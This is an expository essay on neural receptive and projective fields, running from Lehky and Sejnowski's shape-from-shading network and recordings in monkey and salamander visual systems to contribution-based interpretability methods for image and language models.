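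Millikan's account is the closest of these to the idea of a projective field, because it focuses on what happens after the signal. It also explains why a sign unit isn't a bar detector, even though a bar of light drives it harder than any bowl does. Training established how the output units use the sign unit's activity, and that use works when the surface is concave. On this account, a strong response to a bar therefore falsely represents a bowl.

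Millikan's account and one based only on present correlations differ on what the sign unit signals when the network moves to a world lit from below. High activity in the unit now accompanies bumps, so on the correlational account it signals "convex". On Millikan's account, content depends on the conditions that explain why the output layer came to use the activity as it does, so the unit still signals "concave" and is wrong almost every time. The weights are the same on both accounts, so the output layer's wiring alone does not determine what the unit signals, and its history is also needed.

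Millikan's view is harder to apply to the network than to beavers, because the output units do not benefit from being right. Their activity is used only by the program that compares it with the correct answers, and the standard of success comes from Lehky and Sejnowski's purposes. The view fits a cell in an animal's visual cortex better, since the animal's survival provides a standard without any designer.

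In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey questioned whether detectors should be called representations. He asked what a state must do inside a mechanism for it to be useful to call it a representation, and argued that responding reliably to some condition and passing on the effect is not enough. A gun's firing pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger pull. Ramsey applied the same criticism to Dretske's theory, arguing that engineers may install a part because it responds reliably to something, yet the part may still be only a link in a causal chain.

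Adding the projective field does not directly answer this challenge. It describes the unit's downstream links more fully, but a firing pin has such links too. You could describe the whole shape-from-shading network by its weights and activities, and predict every output, without using the word "represents". But that description would leave out the fact that some outputs are mistakes. When the surface is a bump and the concave rows become active, the network is wrong, and the weights don't show this. The sign unit counts as a representation only if that standard of correctness belongs to the network and not just to the people who trained it.

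## Do edge-like cells in the visual cortex read shape from shading?

Lehky and Sejnowski claimed that a cell with an oriented receptive field could have a function other than detecting contours, and their network is enough to support that. They did not claim that cells in the visual cortex analyse shading. In 1990 they added a prediction about the brain, based on their network's output units. Those units respond to bars much as end-stopped complex cells do, so they predicted that some end-stopped complex cells would follow the curvature of a surface, even when the direction of the light changes.

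Lehky and Sejnowski's network classifies a bump lit from below as a bowl, so a cell that works the same way could respond consistently to a shape only when the light came from above. If a cell responds equally to a bump lit from above and from below, its response must depend on information from outside the patch, such as the object's outline.

### How much the resemblance proves

Oriented fields also develop in models with no curvature task. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed this in 1996 with *sparse coding*, a method that describes each image using as few active units as possible. They treated a small patch $I$ of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by the activity $a_i$ of one unit, and looked for the patterns and activities that minimise

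$$\sum_{x}\Big[I(x) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty on activity, and $|a_i|$ is one of several versions they tried. If one pattern with an activity of 1.4 rebuilds a patch exactly, the penalty is $1.4\lambda$, compared with $2\lambda$ if another set of patterns needs two units with an activity of 1 each. Learning therefore favours patterns that often occur whole in photographs. After training on natural scenes, most patterns were small oriented strips like the receptive fields of simple cells.

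Lehky and Sejnowski trained their network to compute curvature from images without edges, while Olshausen and Field trained their model only to describe photographs full of edges with few units active at a time. Both produced oriented receptive fields, so finding such a field in a real cell is very little evidence of which task the cell serves. This supports Lehky and Sejnowski's criticism of the edge-detector reading, but it also means that the resemblance between their hidden units and cortical cells is hardly evidence that the cortex computes curvature.

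A cell in the primary visual cortex, or V1, may serve many tasks. *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* describes a common view in which V1 provides a general-purpose code that many kinds of later processing can use, while areas beyond it solve particular problems, such as telling a figure from its background. If that is right, the same V1 cell could help with both edges and shading, and asking which one a cell is for makes more sense in later areas.

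The resemblance also holds for only some V1 cells. *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization* cites recordings from awake macaques in which many upper-layer cells responded selectively to patterns more complex than a simple oriented strip.

Soon after the *Nature* report, Francis Crick raised a different kind of doubt. *The recent excitement about neural networks* (Crick, 1989) argued that most of these networks were unrealistic in important respects. Back-propagation, for example, needs error signals to travel backwards along the connections, and nobody had found neurons doing this. Crick was criticising a whole fashion in modelling, and among the works he cited was David Zipser and Richard Andersen's 1988 network. They trained it to combine eye position with the position of a spot on the retina, and its hidden units resembled cells in the parietal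 cortex.

The objection does little harm to the argument about receptive fields, because the network is a counterexample however it was trained. It matters more for the prediction that the brain has curvature units. If the cortex does not learn by back-propagation from correct answers, the fact that such training produces these units in a network is a weak reason to expect them in a brain.

### Other models of shape from shading

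Alex Pentland gave oriented filters a role in reading shading by a quite different argument. Pentland (1988), in *Shape Information from Shading*, argued that people interpret shading as if brightness depended linearly on slope. For shallow slopes, the brightness formula for a matte surface does reduce to roughly

$$E \approx l_z - p\,l_x - q\,l_y.$$

Suppose that the surface is a set of gentle ripples with height $z = A\cos(2\pi f x)$, where $f$ is the number of ripples per degree. Its slope is $p = -2\pi f A \sin(2\pi f x)$, so the brightness is

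$$E \approx l_z + 2\pi f A\, l_x \sin(2\pi f x).$$

The image has ripples of the same orientation and spacing as the surface, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. With a lamp 45 degrees to the right, ripples 0.01 degrees high and one degree apart change the brightness by about 0.045 either way, and ripples of the same height but half a degree apart change it by 0.089. You can therefore recover the surface by splitting the image into ripples with filters tuned to orientation and spacing, dividing each filter's output by $2\pi f l_x$, shifting it back by a quarter of a cycle, and adding up the results. For ripples that run in other directions, the part of the light that crosses them replaces $l_x$. Simple cells look like suitable filters, and Pentland developed the idea in *A Possible Neural Mechanism for Computing Shape from Shading* (1989).

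Both proposals use oriented units, but they depend on different components of the image. For a paraboloid, Pentland's approximation gives a constant brightness gradient, to which Lehky and Sejnowski's centre-surround inputs do not respond. Their network relies on the smaller terms that the approximation leaves out. When the lamp is on the line of sight, Pentland's ripples disappear from the image, whereas the network's input units respond most strongly to the curvature. Two mechanisms this different can both use oriented filters, so an oriented receptive field cannot even establish how a cell would read shading, supposing that it does.

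Pentland also found that the mechanism recovers a good deal of shape from line drawings. A filter of this kind would respond strongly to lines, and its response would still contribute to an estimate of shape.

*Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading* (2013) starts from the orientation preferences of V1 cells. Where brightness changes smoothly, the cells that respond most strongly are aligned with the local line of equal brightness. Together they could represent a field of directions across the image, the *shading flow*, from which later stages would compute the surface's shape.

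These directions depend on the lamp as well as on the surface. Suppose a bump has curvatures of 10.8 per degree along the horizontal axis and 4.2 along the vertical, and the lamp is above and to the right, at 45 degrees to both axes in the image. The line of equal brightness through the centre runs at 111 degrees, while on a round bump it would run at 135. If the lamp over the first bump moves to about 69 degrees from the horizontal axis, that bump's line also runs at 135. So a V1 cell that follows the shading flow is not the predicted curvature cell. Later cells would have to separate the surface from the light by comparing directions at many points.

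Koenderink, van Doorn and Pont (2012), in *Shading, a View from the Inside*, criticised the use of computer-vision methods as models of perception, because an observer has no access to the physics those methods start from. Lehky and Sejnowski's network does not contain that physics either, but the program that trained it did, and supplied the true curvatures. An animal would have to learn from something else, perhaps touch or the differences between the images in its two eyes.

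Koenderink and colleagues worked with differences in perceived brightness, which they took to be the logarithm of light intensity. Using the logarithm as the network's input would remove one of its weaknesses, which is that it became much less accurate when a surface's reflectance was halved. Halving the reflectance subtracts the same amount from the logarithm at every point, so the centre-surround units would respond exactly as before.

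The neural model in *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* comes closest to the behavior predicted for a cell. It does not have to locate the light source first, and its output is quite stable when the surface's texture or the lighting changes, even if the lighting varies from place to place. Lehky and Sejnowski's network did worst on texture, although the two sets of tests are too different for a direct comparison. The model makes it more plausible that a single cell could signal curvature under changing light, but it is not evidence that any cell does.

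### Recordings from monkeys

The evidence from the earliest cortical areas is only indirect. Tai Sing Lee and colleagues reported in 2002 that cells in macaque V1 and V2 responded more strongly to a shaded disc that looked like a bump among dents, or a dent among bumps, than to the same disc among others like it. In V1 the effect appeared only after the monkeys had used the images in a task. Information about shape from shading therefore seems to reach these areas, but it may come from higher ones. *Three-dimensional shape from shading is modulated by top-down attention* describes a theory in which odd items stand out only with the help of higher areas and attention.

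More direct evidence comes from V4, an area on the route from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex, where cells respond to whole objects. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, showed two awake macaques pictures of eight lumpy spheres with matte surfaces, each lit from above, below, the left or the right. Shape significantly affected the firing of 53 of the 119 cells that responded, and the direction of the light affected 65.

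Most of these effects were small. Arcizet and colleagues used an index from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of the variation in a cell's firing is due to one factor, and counted a cell as selective for that factor if it scored above 0.10. Twenty-three cells were selective for shape and 23 for light direction, with six in both groups. Seventeen cells, or 14 per cent, were therefore selective for shape but not for light, which is roughly the pattern expected of a cell that follows the surface.

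The cells' selectivity for shape may not have come from the shading, though. One set of control pictures kept each outline but replaced the shading inside it with scattered blobs, and 18 of the 23 shape-selective cells were also selective among these pictures. But the cells' preferences were not simply for outlines, because across the population, the order in which cells preferred the shaded shapes did not carry over to the controls.

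The result for the V4 cells as a group goes against the prediction. Arcizet and colleagues grouped pictures by how similarly the cells responded to them. In one set of 40 cells, the 32 shaded pictures fell into four groups by light direction, with two out of place, and did not group by shape. In another set of 53 cells, the shaded pictures grouped by neither light direction nor shape. Arcizet and colleagues concluded that recognising a shape under different lights takes further processing beyond V4.

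This is still a poor test of what Lehky and Sejnowski predicted, partly because a group of cells need not behave like a few specialised ones. Each picture contained many bumps and hollows, and nobody measured the curvature of the surface in the part that a cell responded to. The lamp also shone from below in a quarter of the pictures. A cell that assumes overhead light, as the network does, would confuse bumps with bowls in those pictures, and the index would count this as an effect of the light. Such a cell's response would depend on the combination of shape and light, as the responses of 45 of the 119 cells did. But a cell that merely reacts to a dark patch in a certain place would show the same dependence.

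Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, found stronger signs of three-dimensional coding in V4. They used a program to evolve solid, branching shapes that made each cell fire more, then compared these with flat versions that had the same outline. Of 143 cells, 94 fired more on average to the solid versions. One of these cells responded to the flat shapes only about 43 per cent as strongly as to the solid ones.

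The outline cannot explain this preference, because both versions had the same outline. But the main set of shapes was lit from the viewer's direction, which gives a bump and a bowl identical shading. Shading could therefore help to reveal how much these surfaces curved, but the cells would have needed the outline or other cues to distinguish outward from inward curvature.

Nielsen (2019), in *Clustering of 3D and 2D Shape Information in Area V4*, reported that cells preferring solid shapes and cells preferring flat ones form separate clusters. The experiment used shaded tubes bent into a C or a V, along with their silhouettes. Srinath and colleagues found a similar mix of preferences in the third layer of AlexNet, an artificial network trained to name the objects in photographs. Lehky and Sejnowski made the same kind of comparison, and this one has the same limit.

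Cells further along the pathway are tuned to the quantities the network estimated. In *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008) found that many inferotemporal cells respond to particular arrangements of surface fragments, which the researchers described by orientation and the two principal curvatures. However, *The Extraction of Depth Structure from Shading and Texture* points out that Yamane and colleagues always combined shading with texture and with the small differences between the two eyes' images, so it is unclear how much the shading contributed.

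*Computational Model for Human 3D Shape Perception From a Single Specular Image* cites work by Srivastava and colleagues in which inferior temporal cells mainly signalled the sign of the curvature, while cells in a parietal area that helps to plan movements also signalled its magnitude. This division resembles the one between the network's sign and magnitude units, but the surfaces' depth came from differences between the two eyes' images, so the findings are not evidence about shading.

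None of these experiments tested the 1990 prediction directly by checking whether end-stopped complex cells keep their preferred curvature when the light changes. End-stopped cells may also help measure how sharply an outline bends in the flat image. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* uses them this way and compares the resulting model with 75 V4 cells. A direct test would therefore have to keep outlines out of the cell's receptive field and fill it with smooth bumps and bowls of known curvature, while the lamp moved around the upper half of the scene. A cell that follows the shading flow would change its preferred surface as the lamp moved, but the cell that Lehky and Sejnowski predicted would not.

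## Measuring projective fields in real nervous systems

Lehky and Sejnowski could read a hidden unit's projective field from a list of its weights. A physiologist would have no such list for a real neuron, even after finding one of the end-stopped cells they predicted. They wrote in 1990 that finding projective fields in the brain was beyond the technology of the day. Physiologists have since measured the projective fields of single cells in the retina, but only parts of those of cells in the visual cortex.

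### What a measurement requires

To find out how a cell affects others, the experimenter has to make it fire, or stop it from firing, and see what changes in other cells. Recording from two cells does not show whether one affects the other, because a third cell may drive both.

Driving one neuron usually changes the firing of its target cells only slightly. Suppose a target cell fires 5 spikes per second on average, with the random variation typical of cortical cells, and driving one of its inputs adds 0.1 spikes per second. Making that difference twice its standard error would take about 4,000 one-second trials with the input driven and 4,000 without. That is more than two hours of recording for one pair of cells and one visual stimulus. Recording many targets at once reduces the time needed per pair, and it is the only way to see the pattern of effects across them.

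The tissue should also be processing a stimulus during the measurement, because a cell's effect may differ between a silent circuit and a busy one. This happens even in Lehky and Sejnowski's network. When an output unit's total input is 0, a hidden unit that adds 1 raises its activity from 0.50 to 0.73. If other hidden units have already brought the total to 2, adding 1 raises the activity only from 0.88 to 0.95. The hidden unit's weight is the same in both cases, but its effect is less than a third as large in the second.

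An anatomist can avoid these problems by tracing the cell's axon to its endings. This shows where the cell's signals can go, but not how strong the connections are or what effects the signals have through other cells. For example, an excitatory cell can silence a distant target by exciting an inhibitory cell in between.

In 2006, measuring the projective fields of cortical neurons was still considered an open problem. Van Hemmen and Sejnowski's collection of unanswered questions, *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience*, included Sejnowski's own chapter, "What Are the Projective Fields of Cortical Neurons?" In another chapter, Henning Scheich and colleagues asked whether activity in sensory cortex reflects the stimulus or what the cortex does with it, which is much the same problem.

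### An amacrine cell in the salamander retina

The retina suits these experiments because it keeps working in a dish and sends its output to the brain through one type of cell, the ganglion cell. An array of electrodes under the tissue can record the spikes of many ganglion cells at once. *Bipolar cells* carry signals from the light-sensitive photoreceptors to the ganglion cells, and two kinds of interneuron modify the signals on the way. Horizontal cells act where photoreceptors meet bipolar cells, and *amacrine cells*, most of which are inhibitory, act where bipolar cells meet ganglion cells.

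De Vries, Baccus and Meister (2011), in *The Projective Field of a Retinal Amacrine Cell*, measured the receptive and projective fields of one type of amacrine cell. Its receptive field was small, and it responded steadily to darkness. Its projective field was much larger and included nearly every ganglion cell within range of its branches. Making the cell more active made nearby ganglion cells less sensitive to light and those farther away more sensitive, but did not change the timing of their responses.

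This reversal with distance also appeared within the receptive field of a single ganglion cell. The amacrine cell must therefore act earlier, at the endings of the bipolar cells that feed the ganglion cell, because each bipolar cell carries signals from a different spot. If it acted on the ganglion cell itself, it would change the response to light in the same direction across the whole field. De Vries and colleagues suggested that the arrangement might help with predictive coding, in which the retina passes on only what could not be predicted from neighbouring points.

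The projective field of this amacrine cell suggests that it adjusts how strongly the retina responds to other things, whereas its receptive field alone would suggest a small detector of dark spots. This supports Lehky and Sejnowski's claim that receptive fields alone mislead. But the result does not fit their diagram, where each outgoing connection is a single positive or negative number. The amacrine cell changes how its targets respond to light, so its effect on a ganglion cell depends on what light arrives and where.

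In *Modulation of input sensitivity and output gain by retinal amacrine cells*, Nategh, Manu and Baccus studied how a single amacrine cell affects ganglion cells while the retina responds to flickering light. They injected a randomly varying current into one amacrine cell and recorded many ganglion cells with 60 electrodes. Some effects changed a ganglion cell's sensitivity to a particular visual feature and others scaled its whole output up or down, a difference that a list of weights would not distinguish.

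Some interneurons have effects that simply add to those of other cells. You can treat such an interneuron's contribution to a ganglion cell's receptive field as the product of its own response to light and its effect on the ganglion cell. Manu, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Synchronous inhibitory pathways create both efficiency and diversity in the retina*, manipulated single interneurons to measure this contribution directly. They found that horizontal cells and amacrine cells make the same contribution to the receptive field's surround, at the same time but over different distances. Here the receptive and projective fields together revealed a function that two quite different types of cell share.

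### Bipolar cells and the ganglion cells they reach

Bipolar cells are the closest thing in the retina to Lehky and Sejnowski's hidden units, since every signal from the photoreceptors has to pass through them. Asari and Meister (2014), in *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells*, inserted a fine electrode into one bipolar cell of a salamander retina at a time. They made the cell more active for one second and less active for another, over and over, while recording the ganglion cells around it. They defined the strength of its effect on a ganglion cell as

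$$\frac{r_{\text{dep}} - r_{\text{hyp}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{dep}}^2 + s_{\text{hyp}}^2)/2}},$$

where $r_{\text{dep}}$ and $r_{\text{hyp}}$ are the ganglion cell's average firing rates when the bipolar cell is more and less active, and the two $s$ terms are the standard deviations of those rates from trial to trial. If a ganglion cell fires 12 spikes per second in one condition and 4 in the other, with standard deviations of 3 and 5, the strength is 8 divided by 4.1, or about 1.9. A negative value means that the ganglion cell fires more when the bipolar cell is less active.

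Only about half of the ganglion cells immediately next to a bipolar cell detectably changed their activity in the same direction as the bipolar cell, and the proportion fell with distance. Changes in the opposite direction were less than a tenth as common. The same bipolar cell could excite one ganglion cell and inhibit another. Because a bipolar cell's direct connections only excite, the inhibition must have passed through amacrine cells.

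A bipolar cell's effects also spread beyond the ganglion cells it could contact directly. Some reached ganglion cells more than 1 mm away, although the branches of the two cells can meet only within about 0.35 mm. The projective field was 0.42 mm across on average, compared with 0.16 mm for the receptive field. Asari and Meister used drugs to find the route. Blocking inhibition strengthened the effects but hardly changed their range. Blocking gap junctions, the electrical links through which neighbouring cells share current, weakened the effects and removed the most distant ones. Tracing a bipolar cell's axon would have missed those distant targets and included many nearby cells on which the bipolar cell had no measurable effect.

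Asari and Meister sorted the bipolar cells and the ganglion cells into four types each, according to whether they responded to light or dark and how quickly. They found effects for every pairing of types except one, for which they had too few recordings. Because a bipolar cell contributes to nearly every kind of output, it is hard to give it a single role like that of a sign unit or an orientation unit. This may be partly due to the classification, which relied on responses to light. Those responses vary continuously in the salamander, and a finer classification might reveal more selective connections.

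The projective fields were still informative in some cases. Some ganglion cells respond when an object moves differently from its background and stay silent when the whole image moves. An earlier computational model of these cells had predicted that they get their input mainly from bipolar cells that respond quickly to darkness, and the measured projective fields confirmed this. This helped to show what that type of bipolar cell does, but only because physiologists already knew what the ganglion cells responded to.

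### Do the two fields together predict the output?

Asari and Meister had measured the receptive fields of the bipolar cells, their projective fields and the receptive fields of the ganglion cells, so they could test whether the first two explain the third. If signals simply add up at each stage, then

$$R_G(x) = \sum_y R_B(x - y)\, P_B(-y),$$

where $R_G$ is the ganglion cell's receptive field, $R_B$ and $P_B$ are the receptive and projective fields of a bipolar cell, and the sum runs over bipolar cells at all positions $y$. This is the same calculation that reduces a network with a hidden layer to a single set of direct weights when its units stay on the straight part of the S-curve.

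The ganglion cells' receptive fields were much smaller than predicted. For bell-shaped fields, the squares of the diameters add, so a receptive field of 0.16 mm and a projective field of 0.42 mm should give the ganglion cell a receptive field of about 0.45 mm. The measured average was 0.24 mm, which would imply a projective field of only about 0.18 mm.

Asari and Meister offered two explanations for this failure. They had measured the projective fields mainly in darkness or steady light, when the retina is quiet and one cell's effects spread easily, but had mapped the receptive fields with a flickering pattern. They had also probably missed many weak inhibitory effects at longer distances, because a single bipolar cell may not excite an amacrine cell enough for it to pass the signal on. Even accurate measurements of a cell's two fields may therefore give the wrong account of its function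 when combined, if they were made under different conditions.

### How the projective field changes with the scene

To see how much the conditions matter, Asari and Meister repeated the measurement while a uniform light flickered over the whole retina. The effects of bipolar cells weakened greatly, the proportion of ganglion cells showing an excitatory effect fell several-fold, and the most distant effects disappeared. Flicker makes a ganglion cell's firing more variable, which increases the formula's denominator and might have caused part of the drop, but Asari and Meister reported that changes in the ganglion cells' firing did not account for it. One of their explanations is that each additional input changes a ganglion cell's voltage less when the cell is already receiving a lot of input, which resembles the flattening of the S-curve.

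They then showed a moving grating only in a ring at least half a millimetre from the bipolar cell. About 25 per cent of the effects weakened, about 10 per cent strengthened and the rest stayed the same. The changes depended on the types of cell involved. Bipolar cells that respond slowly to darkness gained influence over ganglion cells that respond to both light and dark, and lost influence over the other types. Bipolar cells that respond quickly to darkness mostly lost influence over all types.

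The S-curve can't produce this pattern, because it scales the influence of every hidden unit on a given output unit by the same factor. In the retina, a ganglion cell could receive more from one bipolar cell while receiving less from another. Asari and Meister concluded that the distant motion acts on particular connections, probably through amacrine cells at the bipolar cells' endings, and described the result as a switching circuit.

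These cells therefore have different outgoing weights in darkness, during flicker and during motion in the distance, so no single fixed list of weights describes their projective fields. The concept is still valid, since receptive fields also change with the surroundings.

In a motor cell, the inputs can vary while the effect stays nearly the same. Pitkow and Meister's *Neural Computation in Sensory Systems* describes a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. A motor cell that moves the typist's right thumb fires whenever the eyes reach a space between two words. On the ride home, the same thumb rings a bicycle bell, and the cell fires at the sight of pedestrians. Its receptive field has changed completely, but its projective field is still roughly a flick of the thumb. A stable "muscle field" suits a cell like this one, but it suits bipolar cells less well because they are so far from the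 muscles.

### Where cells in the visual cortex send their signals

In the cortex, most of the evidence concerns where a cell's axon goes. Matsui and Ohki (2013), in *Target dependence of orientation and direction selectivity of corticocortical projection neurons*, compared the signals that mouse V1 sends to two neighbouring areas, AL and LM. Anatomists regard AL as the start of a pathway for motion and space, and LM as the start of one for recognising objects. Matsui and Ohki used a virus to give V1 cells a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, then watched those cells' axon endings in AL and LM while anaesthetised mice saw moving stripes.

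The endings in AL were slightly more selective for orientation. On average, stripes perpendicular to the best orientation produced about 15 per cent of the best response in AL and 17 per cent in LM. Stripes moving opposite to the best direction produced about 54 and 58 per cent. The endings in AL also preferred coarser stripes. All these differences match differences between the cells of AL and LM, so V1 seems to sort its signals a little before sending them on.

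The difference is so small that if you measured one V1 cell's orientation selectivity, you could infer almost nothing about whether it sent signals to AL or LM. Lehky and Sejnowski described roughly this situation, in which cells have similar receptive fields but different destinations. But Matsui and Ohki measured the signals arriving in each area, not their effects there, and they could not tell from the axon endings alone whether one cell supplied both areas.

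Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Function of Whole‐Brain Projection at the Single Neuron Level*, labelled a few cells in the upper layers of the mouse visual cortex and recorded their responses to 100 moving gratings in awake animals. They then imaged the whole brain finely enough to trace the cells' axons. They matched 72 cells between the two sets of images and traced 38 of them.

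Of the 38 cells, 97 per cent sent axons to more than one area, with an average of 4.8 areas per cell. The count is generous, because it includes V1 itself and fibre bundles that an axon may only be passing through. Even so, the typical cell in this sample has several destinations, so it could have different effects on different targets.

Zhou and colleagues found no significant correlation between a cell's tuning and whether it projected to any particular area. But with 38 cells, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a modest link. Combinations of destinations were more informative about tuning. When they grouped the cells by tuning, the groups differed in how often they projected to some areas, and cells with more axon in the secondary motor area tended to be more selective for orientation. These patterns come from a small sample and many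 possible comparisons, so they need to be replicated. Axon length is also only a rough measure of a projection's strength, because it doesn't show how many cells the axon contacts or how it affects them.

### Driving one cortical cell

Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey came closer to measuring a projective field in the cortex. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, they used a focused laser to make one cell in the upper layers of mouse V1 fire and imaged its neighbours' activity. The mice were awake and watching visual stimuli, so the experiment met all the requirements for a measurement, but it covered only the local part of the field.

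Chettih and Harvey stimulated excitatory cells, but on average these cells suppressed their neighbours, especially those with similar tuning. Firing a single cell reduced the surrounding population's response to that cell's preferred stimulus by about 2 per cent. Chettih and Harvey interpreted this as competition between cells that signal similar features, which makes the population's activity less redundant.

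Nobody could have inferred that role from the cell's receptive field, which supports the claim that outputs matter. But Chettih and Harvey also needed the receptive fields to interpret the suppression, which is meaningful because it falls on cells with similar tuning. Their experiment left out the cells in other areas that receive the same signal.

A few experiments have traced the effects of a single cortical cell on behaviour. Michael Brecht and colleagues reported in 2004 that making one cell fire in a rat's motor cortex could move the rat's whiskers. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Brecht found that rats could learn to report the firing of a single cell in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers, though only slightly more often than chance. These results show that one cell among millions can have a detectable effect on behaviour. Such a test would reveal much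 less about a cell in V1, which contributes to many actions without directly controlling any.

### Wiring maps with recorded responses

The largest wiring map of this kind is the MICrONS consortium's, published in 2025. The consortium recorded the responses of about 75,000 cells in V1 and three neighbouring areas of one mouse as it watched films, then reconstructed the same tissue with an electron microscope. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. You can look up which cells a given cell contacts and what many of those cells respond to.

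Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the map to study how connections relate to tuning. Excitatory cells with similar responses were more likely to connect, both within V1 and between areas, including through feedback connections from later areas to earlier ones. The targets of a single cell also resembled one another more than this pairwise rule would predict. This second result concerns projective fields, at least anatomical ones. It suggests that a cell tends to connect to targets with something in common, which would make its outputs easier to describe briefly.

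Chettih and Harvey found that firing an excitatory cell, on average, inhibited cells with similar tuning. A physiologist who knew only the direct excitatory connections would have predicted the opposite, because excitatory cells mostly contact cells with similar tuning. Both findings can be right, because an excitatory cell also drives inhibitory cells, whose combined effect on its neighbours may outweigh its own.

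Janne Lappalainen and colleagues tried to infer function from wiring in the fruit fly by training a model on a task. Their model, published in 2024, uses the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The properties of the individual cells and connections were unknown, so the researchers used deep learning to adjust them until the model could detect motion, much as Lehky and Sejnowski trained their network on curvature. The model's units then responded like the real cells across 26 earlier studies. The wiring narrowed the possibilities enough for training to find realistic responses, but the researchers still had to know beforehand that the circuit was for detecting motion.

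## Reading outgoing effects in present-day AI models

Artificial networks lack most of the obstacles that physiologists face when they measure a projective field. Researchers who have a model's weights can read every connection, set any unit to any value, and repeat the run as often as they like. But when researchers began labelling large numbers of units in language models, they relied mostly on what activated each unit.

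### How researchers label a unit

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*. A *feature* is a unit, or a fixed combination of units' activities, that researchers treat as representing one thing. *Steering* means setting a feature to a high value while the model runs, to change the text it writes. *Projection onto the vocabulary* means multiplying a feature's outgoing weights by the weights that produce the logits, to estimate which tokens the feature makes more or less likely.

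Many features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activities from a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of photographs uses the same principle.

The usual way to label a feature is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most, and have another language model describe what they have in common. Steven Bills and colleagues automated the labeling in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe units in GPT-2. They scored each description by how well it predicted the unit's activity, so neither the description nor the test involved the unit's effects.

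Labelling a feature by the passages it responds to is the inference from receptive field to function that Lehky and Sejnowski criticised in 1988. The passages are at least ordinary inputs for the model, unlike the simulated bars of light used to probe their network. But two features that respond to the same passages get the same label, even if one makes a certain word more likely and the other makes it less likely.

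*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what the label can miss. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Either fact alone is misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

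### Contribution: activity multiplied by effect

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "projective field" directly from Lehky and Sejnowski. It defines a unit's *contribution* as its receptive field composed with its projective field. Stephen Baccus, one of the researchers, also worked on the amacrine-cell experiments in the salamander retina.

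In its simplest form, the contribution of hidden unit $j$ to an output $y$ is

$$C_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the unit's activity and the second factor is how much $y$ changes for a small increase in that activity. The receptive field determines the first factor, and the second is the projective field onto one output, measured for one input. Suppose an output simply adds up the effects of three hidden units.

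| Hidden unit | Activity | Change in $y$ per unit of activity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| B | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0.3. Someone who ranked the units by activity would start with B, which lowers the output, then C, which has no effect on it, and would come last to the unit that contributes the most.

The simple formula fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a hidden unit with an activity of 1 has a weight of 6 onto an output unit with the usual S-curve and no other input. The output is 0.998, and it would be 0.5 if the hidden unit were silent, so the hidden unit raises it by 0.498. But the formula gives a contribution of only 0.015, because the S-curve is almost flat at 0.998.

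To avoid this, Melander and colleagues mostly used *integrated gradients*, an existing method that follows the network from a baseline input to the real one. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, the contribution is

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The contributions of all the units in a layer then add up to the total change in the output, and in the example the hidden unit contributes the full 0.498. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a few steps. With ten steps, the number Melander and colleagues used, the example gives about 0.42. This is much closer to the true value than 0.015, but still too low because the curve bends so sharply.

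### What contributions revealed in image networks

Melander and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its units are grouped into *channels*, and the units in each channel detect the same pattern at different places in the image. For each of 50,000 photographs, they calculated how much every channel contributed to the score of the predicted category.

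In every layer they examined, the contributions came from a smaller share of the channels than the activity did, and that share shrank in deeper layers. Many channels were therefore active but contributed little to the answer. Activity in this network is never negative, but contributions can be, so a strongly active channel may be lowering the chosen category's score.

They then looked for channels that act together by training a sparse autoencoder on the contributions. It described each photograph's contributions as a combination of a few *modes*, or groups of channels. For comparison, they did the same with the activities. On average, the modes accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the contributions and 84 per cent of the variation in the activities.

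The modes differed more when the researchers used them to control the network. For the spider category "black widow", they removed 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely related to the category. The network largely lost its ability to recognise black widows, but its accuracy on other photographs hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across the categories, they could abolish recognition by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than by activity.

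The results from ViT-B, an image network built more like a language model, are closest to Lehky and Sejnowski's point. Modes based on activity matched the categories better than modes based on contributions. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in an activity mode harmed recognition of other categories more than of the category it matched. The units that best indicated a category partly hindered its recognition. A researcher who judged them by their responses would have called them detectors for that category and expected the opposite result.

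The method is also useful for models of the retina. Melander and colleagues used a three-layer network that predicts the firing of ganglion cells. Its hidden units closely match recordings from real interneurons that were not used to train it. In the model, a ganglion cell's receptive field changed from moment to moment as different modes became active, from a round centre and surround to oriented or textured patterns. Physiologists could test whether this happens in a real retina by manipulating the corresponding interneurons.

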